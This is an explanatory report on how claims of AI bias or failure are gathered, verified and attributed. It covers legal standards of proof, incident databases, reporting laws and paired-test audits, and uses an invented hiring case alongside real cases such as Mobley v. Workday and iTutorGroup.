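# Evidence for allegations of AI harm: how claims of bias or failure are gathered, verified and attributed

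## What an allegation of AI harm has to prove

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, flag suspected fraud and advise on treatment, and many people consult chatbots themselves. Some people are harmed as a result, or believe they have been. An allegation of AI harm is an untested claim that software treated someone unfairly, or that it failed and somebody got hurt. Journalists, researchers, auditors, regulators and courts all have ways of testing these claims, but they differ on how much evidence is enough.

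*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for editors of a public catalogue of reported AI harms, defines an AI system broadly. The system includes the model (the trained program that produces the outputs) and the interface, data, operators and working routines around it. This breadth matters because a sound model can still cause harm if a setting is badly chosen. The developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the technology. The deployer is whoever chose it and used it on real people or tasks, and one company can be both. An AI incident is a specific event in which someone alleges harm, or a near miss, and an AI system played a part.

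A lawsuit contains allegations. An email or computer log documents that something happened, but often not why. Proof also requires someone to examine the documents and decide that they meet a particular standard.

### One applicant, five questions

In an invented case, Ruth, a 54-year-old bookkeeper, applies online for a payroll job at a hospital group shortly before midnight and is rejected by email at 1:40 a.m. The hospital group rents screening software from a vendor. The software scores each application from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone below a cut-off that the hospital group sets. Ruth believes the software lowered her score because of her age.

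Ruth can show that the event happened with the email, a copy of her application and the job advertisement. She already has this evidence, but it establishes only that the hospital turned her down, and a person rather than an AI system could have made that decision.

Ruth has to show that the hospital used the system on her. The hour her rejection email arrived is indirect evidence. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in a real American lawsuit against the software company Workday, relies on similar evidence. According to ASE, an employers' association, he alleged that some rejections arrived at one or two in the morning. But a simple rule that rejects everyone who ticks "no" beside a licence question also works at any hour, and involves no AI. The hospital's contract with the vendor would show that it had the software, but not whether anyone had switched it on for payroll jobs. Ruth needs a log entry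 with her application, her score, the cut-off and the version of the software that was running.

Suppose she gets it, and her score was 31 against a cut-off of 50. That score may be fair, or it may be wrong or biased. The software may have misread the layout of her résumé and recorded nineteen years of payroll work as none, which anyone can check by comparing the résumé with what the software extracted. Or it may have read her résumé correctly but tend to score older applicants lower. To find that out, she would need the scores and ages of many other applicants as well as her own file.

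Even a wrong score may not have changed the outcome. If the hospital had already filled the post, or the job required a certificate that Ruth lacks, she would not have been hired anyway. The but-for test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the system. The evidence for it is in the hiring file, which shows what the recruiter saw and when, and what happened to similar applicants who scored above 50. Companies contest this point hard. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a 2023 suit by families of deceased patients against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that a program called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the program had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth answers that the program was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.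 If that is right, proof of the error rate would not show whether the errors affected any patient.

An allegation has to show who is responsible. In Ruth's case, the vendor trained the software and the hospital chose the cut-off. A fault in the résumé reader would suggest that the vendor is responsible, while a cut-off set far above the vendor's advice would suggest that the hospital is. As Killoran and Park put it, courts ask which people made which decisions under what obligations, so the evidence is contracts, instructions, test reports and internal messages. Developers may face claims under product liability (the law on defective goods) and deployers may face claims of negligence, while a user's carelessness can count against the user.

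Hiring software makes these roles hard to separate. The court in Mobley's case declined to treat Workday as an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

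### Bias across many cases, failure in one

Ruth's two complaints about her score require different kinds of proof. A misread résumé is a failure, and one instance is enough to prove it. Atherton and McGregor describe a failure as a system producing, omitting or doing something harmful, contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines bias in the statistical sense as a tendency to distort results systematically, whereas random error may distort any one result but balances out on average. Nobody can tell bias from random error by looking at a single rejection. American courts add two legal senses. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or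 age. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Suppose the hospital's records show that 60 of 400 applicants over 40 went forward, compared with 180 of 600 younger applicants. The selection rates, meaning the share of each group that went forward, are 15% and 30%. That difference is marked, but it doesn't show why Ruth was rejected. Seven in ten younger applicants were also rejected, so she might well have been rejected even if both groups had the younger group's selection rate. The résumé error could also have kept her from getting the job while affecting all ages equally, in which case she was harmed but not by age bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) acknowledges the same limit in audits, noting that a statistical test of a whole system will not necessarily reveal a mistake in a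 specific instance.

A single document can prove bias if it shows, for example, that the software was instructed to reject everyone born before 1975. More often the evidence is a study of many decisions. Atherton and McGregor have editors file a study that reports only a pattern as an "issue", not as an incident. A well-documented bias can therefore stay out of the incident count until someone connects it to an identifiable event.

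### How sure is sure enough

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a forum's ability to request information about an agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. The people who might judge Ruth's claim have these powers to very different degrees. In general, the more a decision could harm the accused, the more proof it requires.

Database editors require the least proof. Under the guide by Atherton and McGregor, an entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Editors record the allegation without judging whether it is true. They write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending and keep the word if the parties settle without an admission. They state a violation as fact only when a regulator or court has formally found one.

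Journalists have no single rule, but newsrooms commonly want documents or a second source independent of the first, and they give the company a chance to reply. They tend to want more evidence when a story names a culprit, because of the risk of a libel suit. A reporter can also accurately write that Ruth has sued and what she alleges without having established that the software is biased, though readers often miss the difference between reporting an allegation and confirming it.

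A scientist starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the data would be surprising were it true. Cen and Alur set out an audit in this form. One of their examples, in simplified notation, is

g = |r₁ − r₂| − η

where r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates of two groups and η is the largest gap that the standard tolerates. The system complies if g is zero or less. With η at 5 percentage points, the hospital's figures give 15 − 5 = 10 points, a breach. But those rates come from a sample, and chance alone produces gaps. Had the records held only 20 older applicants, with 3 going forward, and 30 younger ones, with 9, the rates would be the same and the evidence weak, because luck produces a gap that wide fairly often in groups so small. The scientist therefore fixes in advance how often a false alarm is acceptable, by convention usually 5% of the time, and calls a result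 statistically significant only if it clears that bar. The procedure is lopsided. A significant result counts against the presumption, while a result that falls short does not confirm it, so a small study that finds no significant bias has not shown the software to be fair.

Regulators work in stages. In the United States, a worker can file a job discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with little more evidence than Ruth has. The agency investigates, using its power to demand records, and then decides whether there is "reasonable cause" to believe that discrimination occurred, which takes less proof than winning in court. Schwartz and colleagues found that American regulators and courts have no uniform approach to measuring unlawful bias.

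In a civil trial, the plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Most rulings that make the news come before trial and require less of the plaintiff. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a defendant who files a motion to dismiss argues that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if everything in the complaint is true, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved any facts.

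Mobley's case has produced several rulings at such stages, none of which decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026, HR Dive reported, Judge Rita Lin dismissed a claim of disparate impact by race but allowed several others to proceed, including one by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer. The following month she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

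Criminal courts require the most proof. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious crimes they must also prove a guilty state of mind. Hiring discrimination seldom leads to a criminal case. A death might, and the family could then win damages from a company in a civil case on evidence that would not convict anyone.

### Who has to prove it

The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be, while the burden of proof determines who must supply it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the burden as responsibility for raising an issue, producing evidence on it and persuading the judge or jury. If the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, the side with the burden loses. The prosecution has the burden in a criminal trial, and Ruth initially has it in her lawsuit.

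The burden of proof can shift from the claimant to the defendant. Under US federal age discrimination law, once applicants have shown that a particular practice falls more heavily on older people, the employer has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") also eases the claimant's task when the claimant can't get direct evidence and the defendant is better placed to explain what happened.

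What an auditor presumes at the start affects how much evidence a company will disclose. Cen and Alur point out that a company has no reason to volunteer data if the auditor presumes that its system complies, since gaps in the data work in its favour, but has a strong reason to do so if the auditor presumes the opposite. They find that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, leaves the presumption unclear, because the city's rules ask for statistically significant results without saying what auditors should presume. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data until the result is significant makes no sense.

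### Who holds the evidence

Ruth therefore has the burden of proof, and her evidence is an email and a résumé. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies usually have and their challengers usually lack. The table applies their list to her case.

| Resource | What it would give Ruth | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The screening model itself, to try out on other applications | Vendor |
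| Data | The examples the vendor trained it on; the ages and results of other applicants | Vendor; hospital |
| Documentation | Design decisions, test reports, advice to customers on cut-offs | Vendor; hospital for its own policies |
| Logs | Her score, the time, the software version, any action by a recruiter | Hospital or vendor |
| Expertise | People who know what to ask for and can interpret it | Vendor; outside experts for a fee |
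| Computing power | Machine time to run large numbers of tests | Vendor |
| Infrastructure | Tools for running tests and searching records | Vendor |

Public debate has focused on access to models and data. Cen and colleagues think expertise, computing power and infrastructure matter as much. Logs are no use to a claimant who cannot read them or pay someone who can. They also argue that one resource can often substitute for another. For example, good documentation and enough computing power may partly make up for limited access to a model. To support a claim of hiring discrimination, they suggest, a claimant might need at least the ability to query the system, information on how the employer used it, and possibly a sample of real applications with the applicants' identities restored. Companies often fight such requests, citing trade secrets or privacy.

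Audits turn much of this material into findings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. An auditor's independence depends on who pays for the work. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation being examined, external auditors, who are hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, who are neither employed nor hired by it. A clean report on the screening software from a firm that the vendor chose and paid deserves a closer reading than the same report from a regulator.

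It also depends on what the auditor could see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send in made-up résumés and read the scores that come back. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal values, which is like taking the car apart. Ruth has less information than either kind of access would provide. She has one application and one rejection, and she won't have a score until somebody hands over the log.

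Researchers disagree about how far black-box testing can go. Cen and Alur call it the indispensable minimum because it examines the actual system, whereas the same training data or design can produce many different models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had argued earlier the same year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that testers cannot try every input and so miss rare faults, and that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. They want auditors to have white-box access as well as "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access is hard to do without, at least for deciding who is responsible. Ruth could not learn from the scores or the model's internal values what the vendor's staff knew about older applicants when they sold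 the software to the hospital.

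## Incident reports and databases

Ruth cannot prove her case without the hospital's records, but she can make her complaint public. If a newspaper covers it, the story may be added to an incident database, a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI. Policymakers and researchers use these catalogues to find out what goes wrong and how often. The three they cite most often are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.

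### From news story to database entry

Suppose a local paper writes about Ruth and a reader submits the article to the AIID. The database's editors follow the second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated 1 October 2026. An editor first files the article as a *report*, a source document stored with its original title, author, date and wording. Editors remove adverts and menus but may not paraphrase or improve the text. They prefer court filings, regulators' notices and independent journalism as sources. They could accept Ruth's own social media post if it were the only direct evidence and someone could preserve or corroborate it.

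The editor then looks for an existing *incident record*, the database's own short account of one event. Many reports can belong to one record. If a second newspaper covers Ruth's story, or she sues the following year, the editor attaches the new documents to the existing record, so a rejection covered in five articles still counts as one incident.

If there is no record yet, the editor applies the but-for test, though more loosely than a court would. The source must establish that AI took part, but the system need not be the only or main cause, and the source need not show a technical defect or a breach of the law. An email that arrived at 1:40 a.m. would be weak evidence by itself, whereas the hospital's admission that AI software screened out payroll applicants would probably be enough. Editors are not allowed to guess the vendor's name from its market share.

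The harm must also amount to more than annoyance. The database normally excludes a false citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft, but it includes one that appears in a court filing. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked as its designers intended.

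Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed party and the system. The title for Ruth's case might be "Hospital Group's Screening Software Allegedly Rejected Older Job Applicant". The record would use the date of the rejection, if the source gives it, rather than the date of the article. The editor would tag the harmed party as a class, such as "older job applicants", and leave out Ruth's name unless she had a public role, such as plaintiff.

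If the hospital later showed that a tick-box rule had rejected Ruth and no AI was involved, the editors might have to reclassify the record or remove it. Unless a court or regulator rules on her claim, the entry shows only that someone made the allegation publicly and that a source supports its main points. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

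### How each database finds its cases

The AIID depends on people to submit reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors seem to submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading. Submissions were even more concentrated in May 2024, when four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The *Guardian* was the most common source.

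The AIAAIC repository, which volunteers maintain, also takes submissions from anyone. Its scope is wider because it includes controversies, such as Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images. Agarwal and Nene point out that whether this is an "incident" depends on the definition. The repository records the country and sector of each case, which the AIID did not do at the time, but it doesn't record who submitted the case. Of its 905 entries in May 2024, 424 concerned the United States alone. The two databases had only six data fields in common, so researchers could not easily merge them.

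The OECD monitor finds its cases automatically. A commercial service gathers news from around the world and groups articles that seem to cover the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. As a result, the monitor lists far more cases than the AIID. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents.

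Some of that lead comes from double counting. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first may create a second entry for the same event. It also picks up general articles about a trend. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) left the monitor out of their study of 499 incidents, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, because they wanted cases that people had submitted and reviewed by hand, and because they considered the OECD's definition too broad.

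### Which harms drop out

All three databases rely heavily on news coverage, and much harm is never covered. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition.

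A case like Ruth's could fail to reach the database at any of these points. Most rejected applicants never learn that software scored them, and one who suspects unfairness may blame the recruiter. The hospital may delete its logs on schedule. A settlement may require the applicant to keep quiet. Contributors may never see a story in a small local paper, and the AIID would record an article about low selection rates for older applicants as an issue if it described no identifiable event. If half the harms that reached each of the six filters got through, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

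Some harms are also more likely than others to reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues give a high chance to sudden, dramatic events with articulate English-speaking victims, such as a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate chance to bias cases that reach the courts, and the lowest chance to slow, diffuse harms. Their example of the last group is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single borrower can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

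Li and colleagues note that harms that build up over months or years are also unlikely to surface, because both the AIID and the AIAAIC repository define an incident as a single event. Even a notorious case can be hard to record as a single event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful part of the algorithm came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or each family's experience as a separate one, and the choice changes the count enormously.

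Other harms are in the databases but hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for cases in which AI had hurt workers. The AIID had no filter for them, so Ledford searched the 721 incidents it then held for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and found 57 labour-related incidents. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

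The OECD monitor did have a "workers" tag, which returned 600 incidents for the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. But the tag also covered people who build AI systems, and 35% of the entries described future threats. The two totals cover different periods and use different definitions, so policymakers cannot use either to determine how often AI harms workers.

### Why a count is not a rate

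Even if every harm passed through the filters equally well, a rising count could have several explanations. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In simplified form,

N = p × E × r

where N is the number of recorded incidents, p is the share of harms that get recorded, E is exposure, meaning the amount of use that could lead to harm, and r is the number of harms per unit of use. If a database has 20 cases one year and 60 the next, the systems may have become three times as dangerous. But three times as many people may have used them, or journalists may have become three times as likely to write about them.

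The same problem affects comparisons between companies. In the May 2024 figures from Agarwal and Nene, Tesla had the most incidents of any deployer in the AIID, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36. This ranking doesn't show that Tesla's systems are the most dangerous, because a company's total also depends on how many products it has, how many people use them and how editors tag the entries. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure.

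Better data make it possible to estimate a crash rate for self-driving cars. American regulators have required certain manufacturers and operators to report specified crashes since 2021, so the share recorded should be high and fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of about 90%. Over the same period, they estimate, the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. The crash counts are more reliable than the mileage, which the researchers pieced together from an industry association's estimates and milestones announced by the operator Waymo, but some crashes may be counted more than once.

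Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts keep count and rate apart by starting with a precise question in a fixed format called SORT, which stands for the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to be counted and the *timeframe*. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For Ruth's hospital, it could be "Among applicants over 40 whom the software scored, how many did it wrongly reject per year?" To fill in the format, the analyst has to decide whether to count people, decisions or systems, and specify the denominator.

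The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and labels the trend. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising. If the data can't support any of these labels, the trend is "unclassifiable", as in the researchers' own cases on AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

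### Counting harmful chatbot replies

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the number of conversations each year in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. This number depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count assessed from those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
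| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The range in the second row is so wide because one AIID entry can describe a single victim or hundreds. The researchers therefore had a language model give each entry a low and a high estimate of the number of harms. A program then added up the low estimates to get the bottom of the range and the high estimates to get the top.

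Both matches for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies, and three were composite entries about a general problem. One composite entry concerned a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented personalities. The other two account for the jump of four to five orders of magnitude. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

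Two documents about large groups of users or chatbots had entered a list that otherwise consisted mostly of individual events and tests, so nobody had reported ten thousand new cases. The OpenAI statement also fits the question poorly, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking has not necessarily received a harmful reply. In SORT terms, that number measures opportunity more than risk events. Under the researchers' own procedure, the program should abstain if either year has fewer than three full matches. 2024 had only two, so these entries cannot support a trend.

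The OECD monitor seemed to show a similar increase, from 8 matches in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates by hand, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers therefore based their main estimate on other sources. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to all American chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were harmful: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these figures, the number of harmful replies rose by about two thirds, but their share of the relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%, which makes the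 trend "mitigating".

This estimate is much more informative than the database count, but it rests largely on one company's figures about its own product. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the harmful share in ordinary ones may well have been lower. Other chatbots may not have improved at the same pace, and OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, "mitigating" got a weight of only 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". A national estimate also cannot decide any of the lawsuits families have brought over individual deaths.

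### What companies did afterwards

Incident databases also contain some evidence of what happened after a harm became known. The AIID's founders modelled it on aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings so that the whole industry can learn from a crash. News articles about AI rarely contain that much technical detail, so since 2023 the editors have tagged official responses, in which an organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system publicly acknowledges the incident.

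*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025, and found recorded responses to only 48 incidents. The late start of response tagging explains little of this, because the share was still only 5.8% among incidents added after tagging began. Clear responsibility did not seem to make a response much more likely, as many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. There was also tentative evidence that harmed organisations got more substantive responses than harmed individual users.

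In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues looked for reparative actions, meaning anything from an apology to a change in the law, in 1,060 cases from the AIAAIC repository. In 51% of them, the company or other alleged wrongdoer had communicated publicly about the harm. The gap between this figure and the AIID's 5% probably comes more from how responses were measured than from how companies behaved. The AIID's tag requires a direct, official acknowledgement, whereas Xiao and colleagues searched case summaries and news articles for explanations and apologies of any kind.

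A quarter of the study's cases involved some form of remedy. Only 6% mentioned compensation, and in 4% the organisation withdrew a product or feature. The researchers had a language model classify most of the cases, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a test sample. With that error rate, a figure as small as 4% could be quite inaccurate. Companies may also pay people or fix a system without announcing it, so the study shows only that public compensation is rare.

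### What companies must report by law

Companies know about AI incidents that journalists never hear of, and some lawmakers have begun to require companies to report them. These duties are narrow so far. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically on reporting AI incidents.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software, go to national authorities under Article 73.

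The start date for Article 73 is less certain. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so its start date may not have changed. But a duty to report on high-risk systems can have little effect until the rules for those systems apply. If Ruth had applied to a hospital in Munich, probably nobody would have had to report her rejection yet.

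Even after 2027, not every harm will qualify as a serious incident under the Act. The definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which might cover discriminatory hiring, but Mengesha and colleagues think it excludes many harms that most people would call serious. They add that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them.

The American laws cover a handful of companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California uses the same threshold, according to *New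 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A vendor of résumé-screening software is very unlikely to train a model that large.

The threshold for harm is also high. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over fifty people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. Developers must also report some smaller events that injure or kill someone, such as a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work). The list of reportable events does not include biased decisions or wrongly denied benefits.

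The reporting section of the Act, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the state office only has to review those from developers.

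Outsiders will see very little of these reports, which are exempt from New York's public-records law even if the office passes them to another agency. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Journalists will therefore need other sources to find out whether a particular company reported an incident in 2027.

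## Testing a system from the outside

Anyone who can put something into a system and see what comes out can produce new evidence without waiting for a company or a newspaper to report a problem, and other people can repeat the test. Ruth could submit two applications that differ only in her age and compare the results, which researchers call a paired test. Researchers also use automated fake accounts, collect outputs that are already public, and ask users to donate their own data.

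### From matched testers to algorithm audits

Social scientists ran paired tests on people long before they ran them on software. In the classic design, which Kun describes, two testers who differ in only one trait, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. The researchers repeat this many times and look for a consistent difference in treatment.

Later researchers replaced the testers with written applications, which let them control every word. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a similar experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and found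 a gap of 1.6 points between applications to the same employer.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues applied the idea to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). They proposed five designs: reading the code, surveying users, scraping (collecting web pages automatically), creating fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers. Reading the code usually requires the company's cooperation, but the other four can work without it.

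### What 500 pairs can show

Suppose an auditor gets a trial account for the hospital's screening software and prepares 500 CVs, each in two copies. The copies are identical except that one has a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The software either advances or rejects each copy.

| | Second name advanced | Second name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First name advanced | 210 | 60 |
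| First name rejected | 35 | 195 |

The software advanced 54% of the CVs with the first name and 49% with the second, a gap of 5 percentage points. Both copies got the same result in 405 pairs, so only the other 95, which statisticians call discordant pairs, can show which name the software favoured.

If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

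z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 35) / √95 = 25 / 9.75 ≈ 2.6

Here b and c are the two discordant counts. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about one in a hundred tests, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points.

This is strong evidence that the names affected this version of the software, at this cut-off, on these CVs. The CVs in each pair listed the same experience and education, so those can't explain the gap. But the auditor must use many names. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that with one name per group, nobody can tell the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name. The pairs must also be reasonably independent. If the auditor had made all 500 pairs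 from 25 basic CVs, z would probably overstate the evidence.

The result is much weaker evidence about real hiring. A small change in score changes the outcome only near the cut-off, and the hospital's applicants may be closer to it or further from it than the auditor's CVs. The hospital may use a different cut-off, and its recruiters may overrule the software. Real applicants also differ in their schools, addresses and career breaks, so software that ignores names could still reject more people from one group. Checking for this requires the selection rates of real applicants. The 60 applicants who lost out under the second name are fictitious, so the test does not identify any real person who was harmed.

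Ruth's complaint would be harder to test, because changing an applicant's age often means changing something else. If the auditor changes a 54-year-old bookkeeper's age to 30, the younger version must have either less experience or an impossible career history. The test is much cleaner if the application has a separate date-of-birth box.

### A changed birth date at iTutorGroup

In early 2020 a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The company's software rejected her immediately. According to Legal Dive, she applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which sued the company in May 2022.

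The EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to settle the agency's lawsuit, which alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The press release also states, without "allegedly", that the company rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

No court found that as a fact. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) made the settlement binding, but it contains no admission or findings of fact, and in it the defendants deny all the allegations. It also describes the alleged rule slightly differently, as applying to women "over the age of 55" and men "over the age of 60", which would not cover women aged exactly 55 or men aged exactly 60.

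The company's records might have answered the question, but the parties settled before they exchanged evidence about the applicants whom the software had rejected. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that they had planned to leave that evidence for a second phase, after examining whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors.

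The EEOC's complaint alleged that the form asked for a date of birth and that the software applied a fixed rule, rejecting anyone above a certain age. Many news reports called this an AI case, but the law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint did not expressly mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

A fixed rule is the easiest kind of discrimination to detect with a paired test, because it produces the same result every time. But one pair did not rule out other explanations, such as a vacancy that appeared overnight. It also could not show the exact age cut-offs, or that they differed for men and women. A tester could look for both by submitting the same application repeatedly and changing only the birth year, first as a woman and then as a man.

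Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes giving people a legal right to test decisions that affect them by changing an input and checking whether the outcome changes, without seeing inside the model. A rejected applicant would no longer need to invent a date of birth to run such a test.

### Fake accounts, public outputs and donated data

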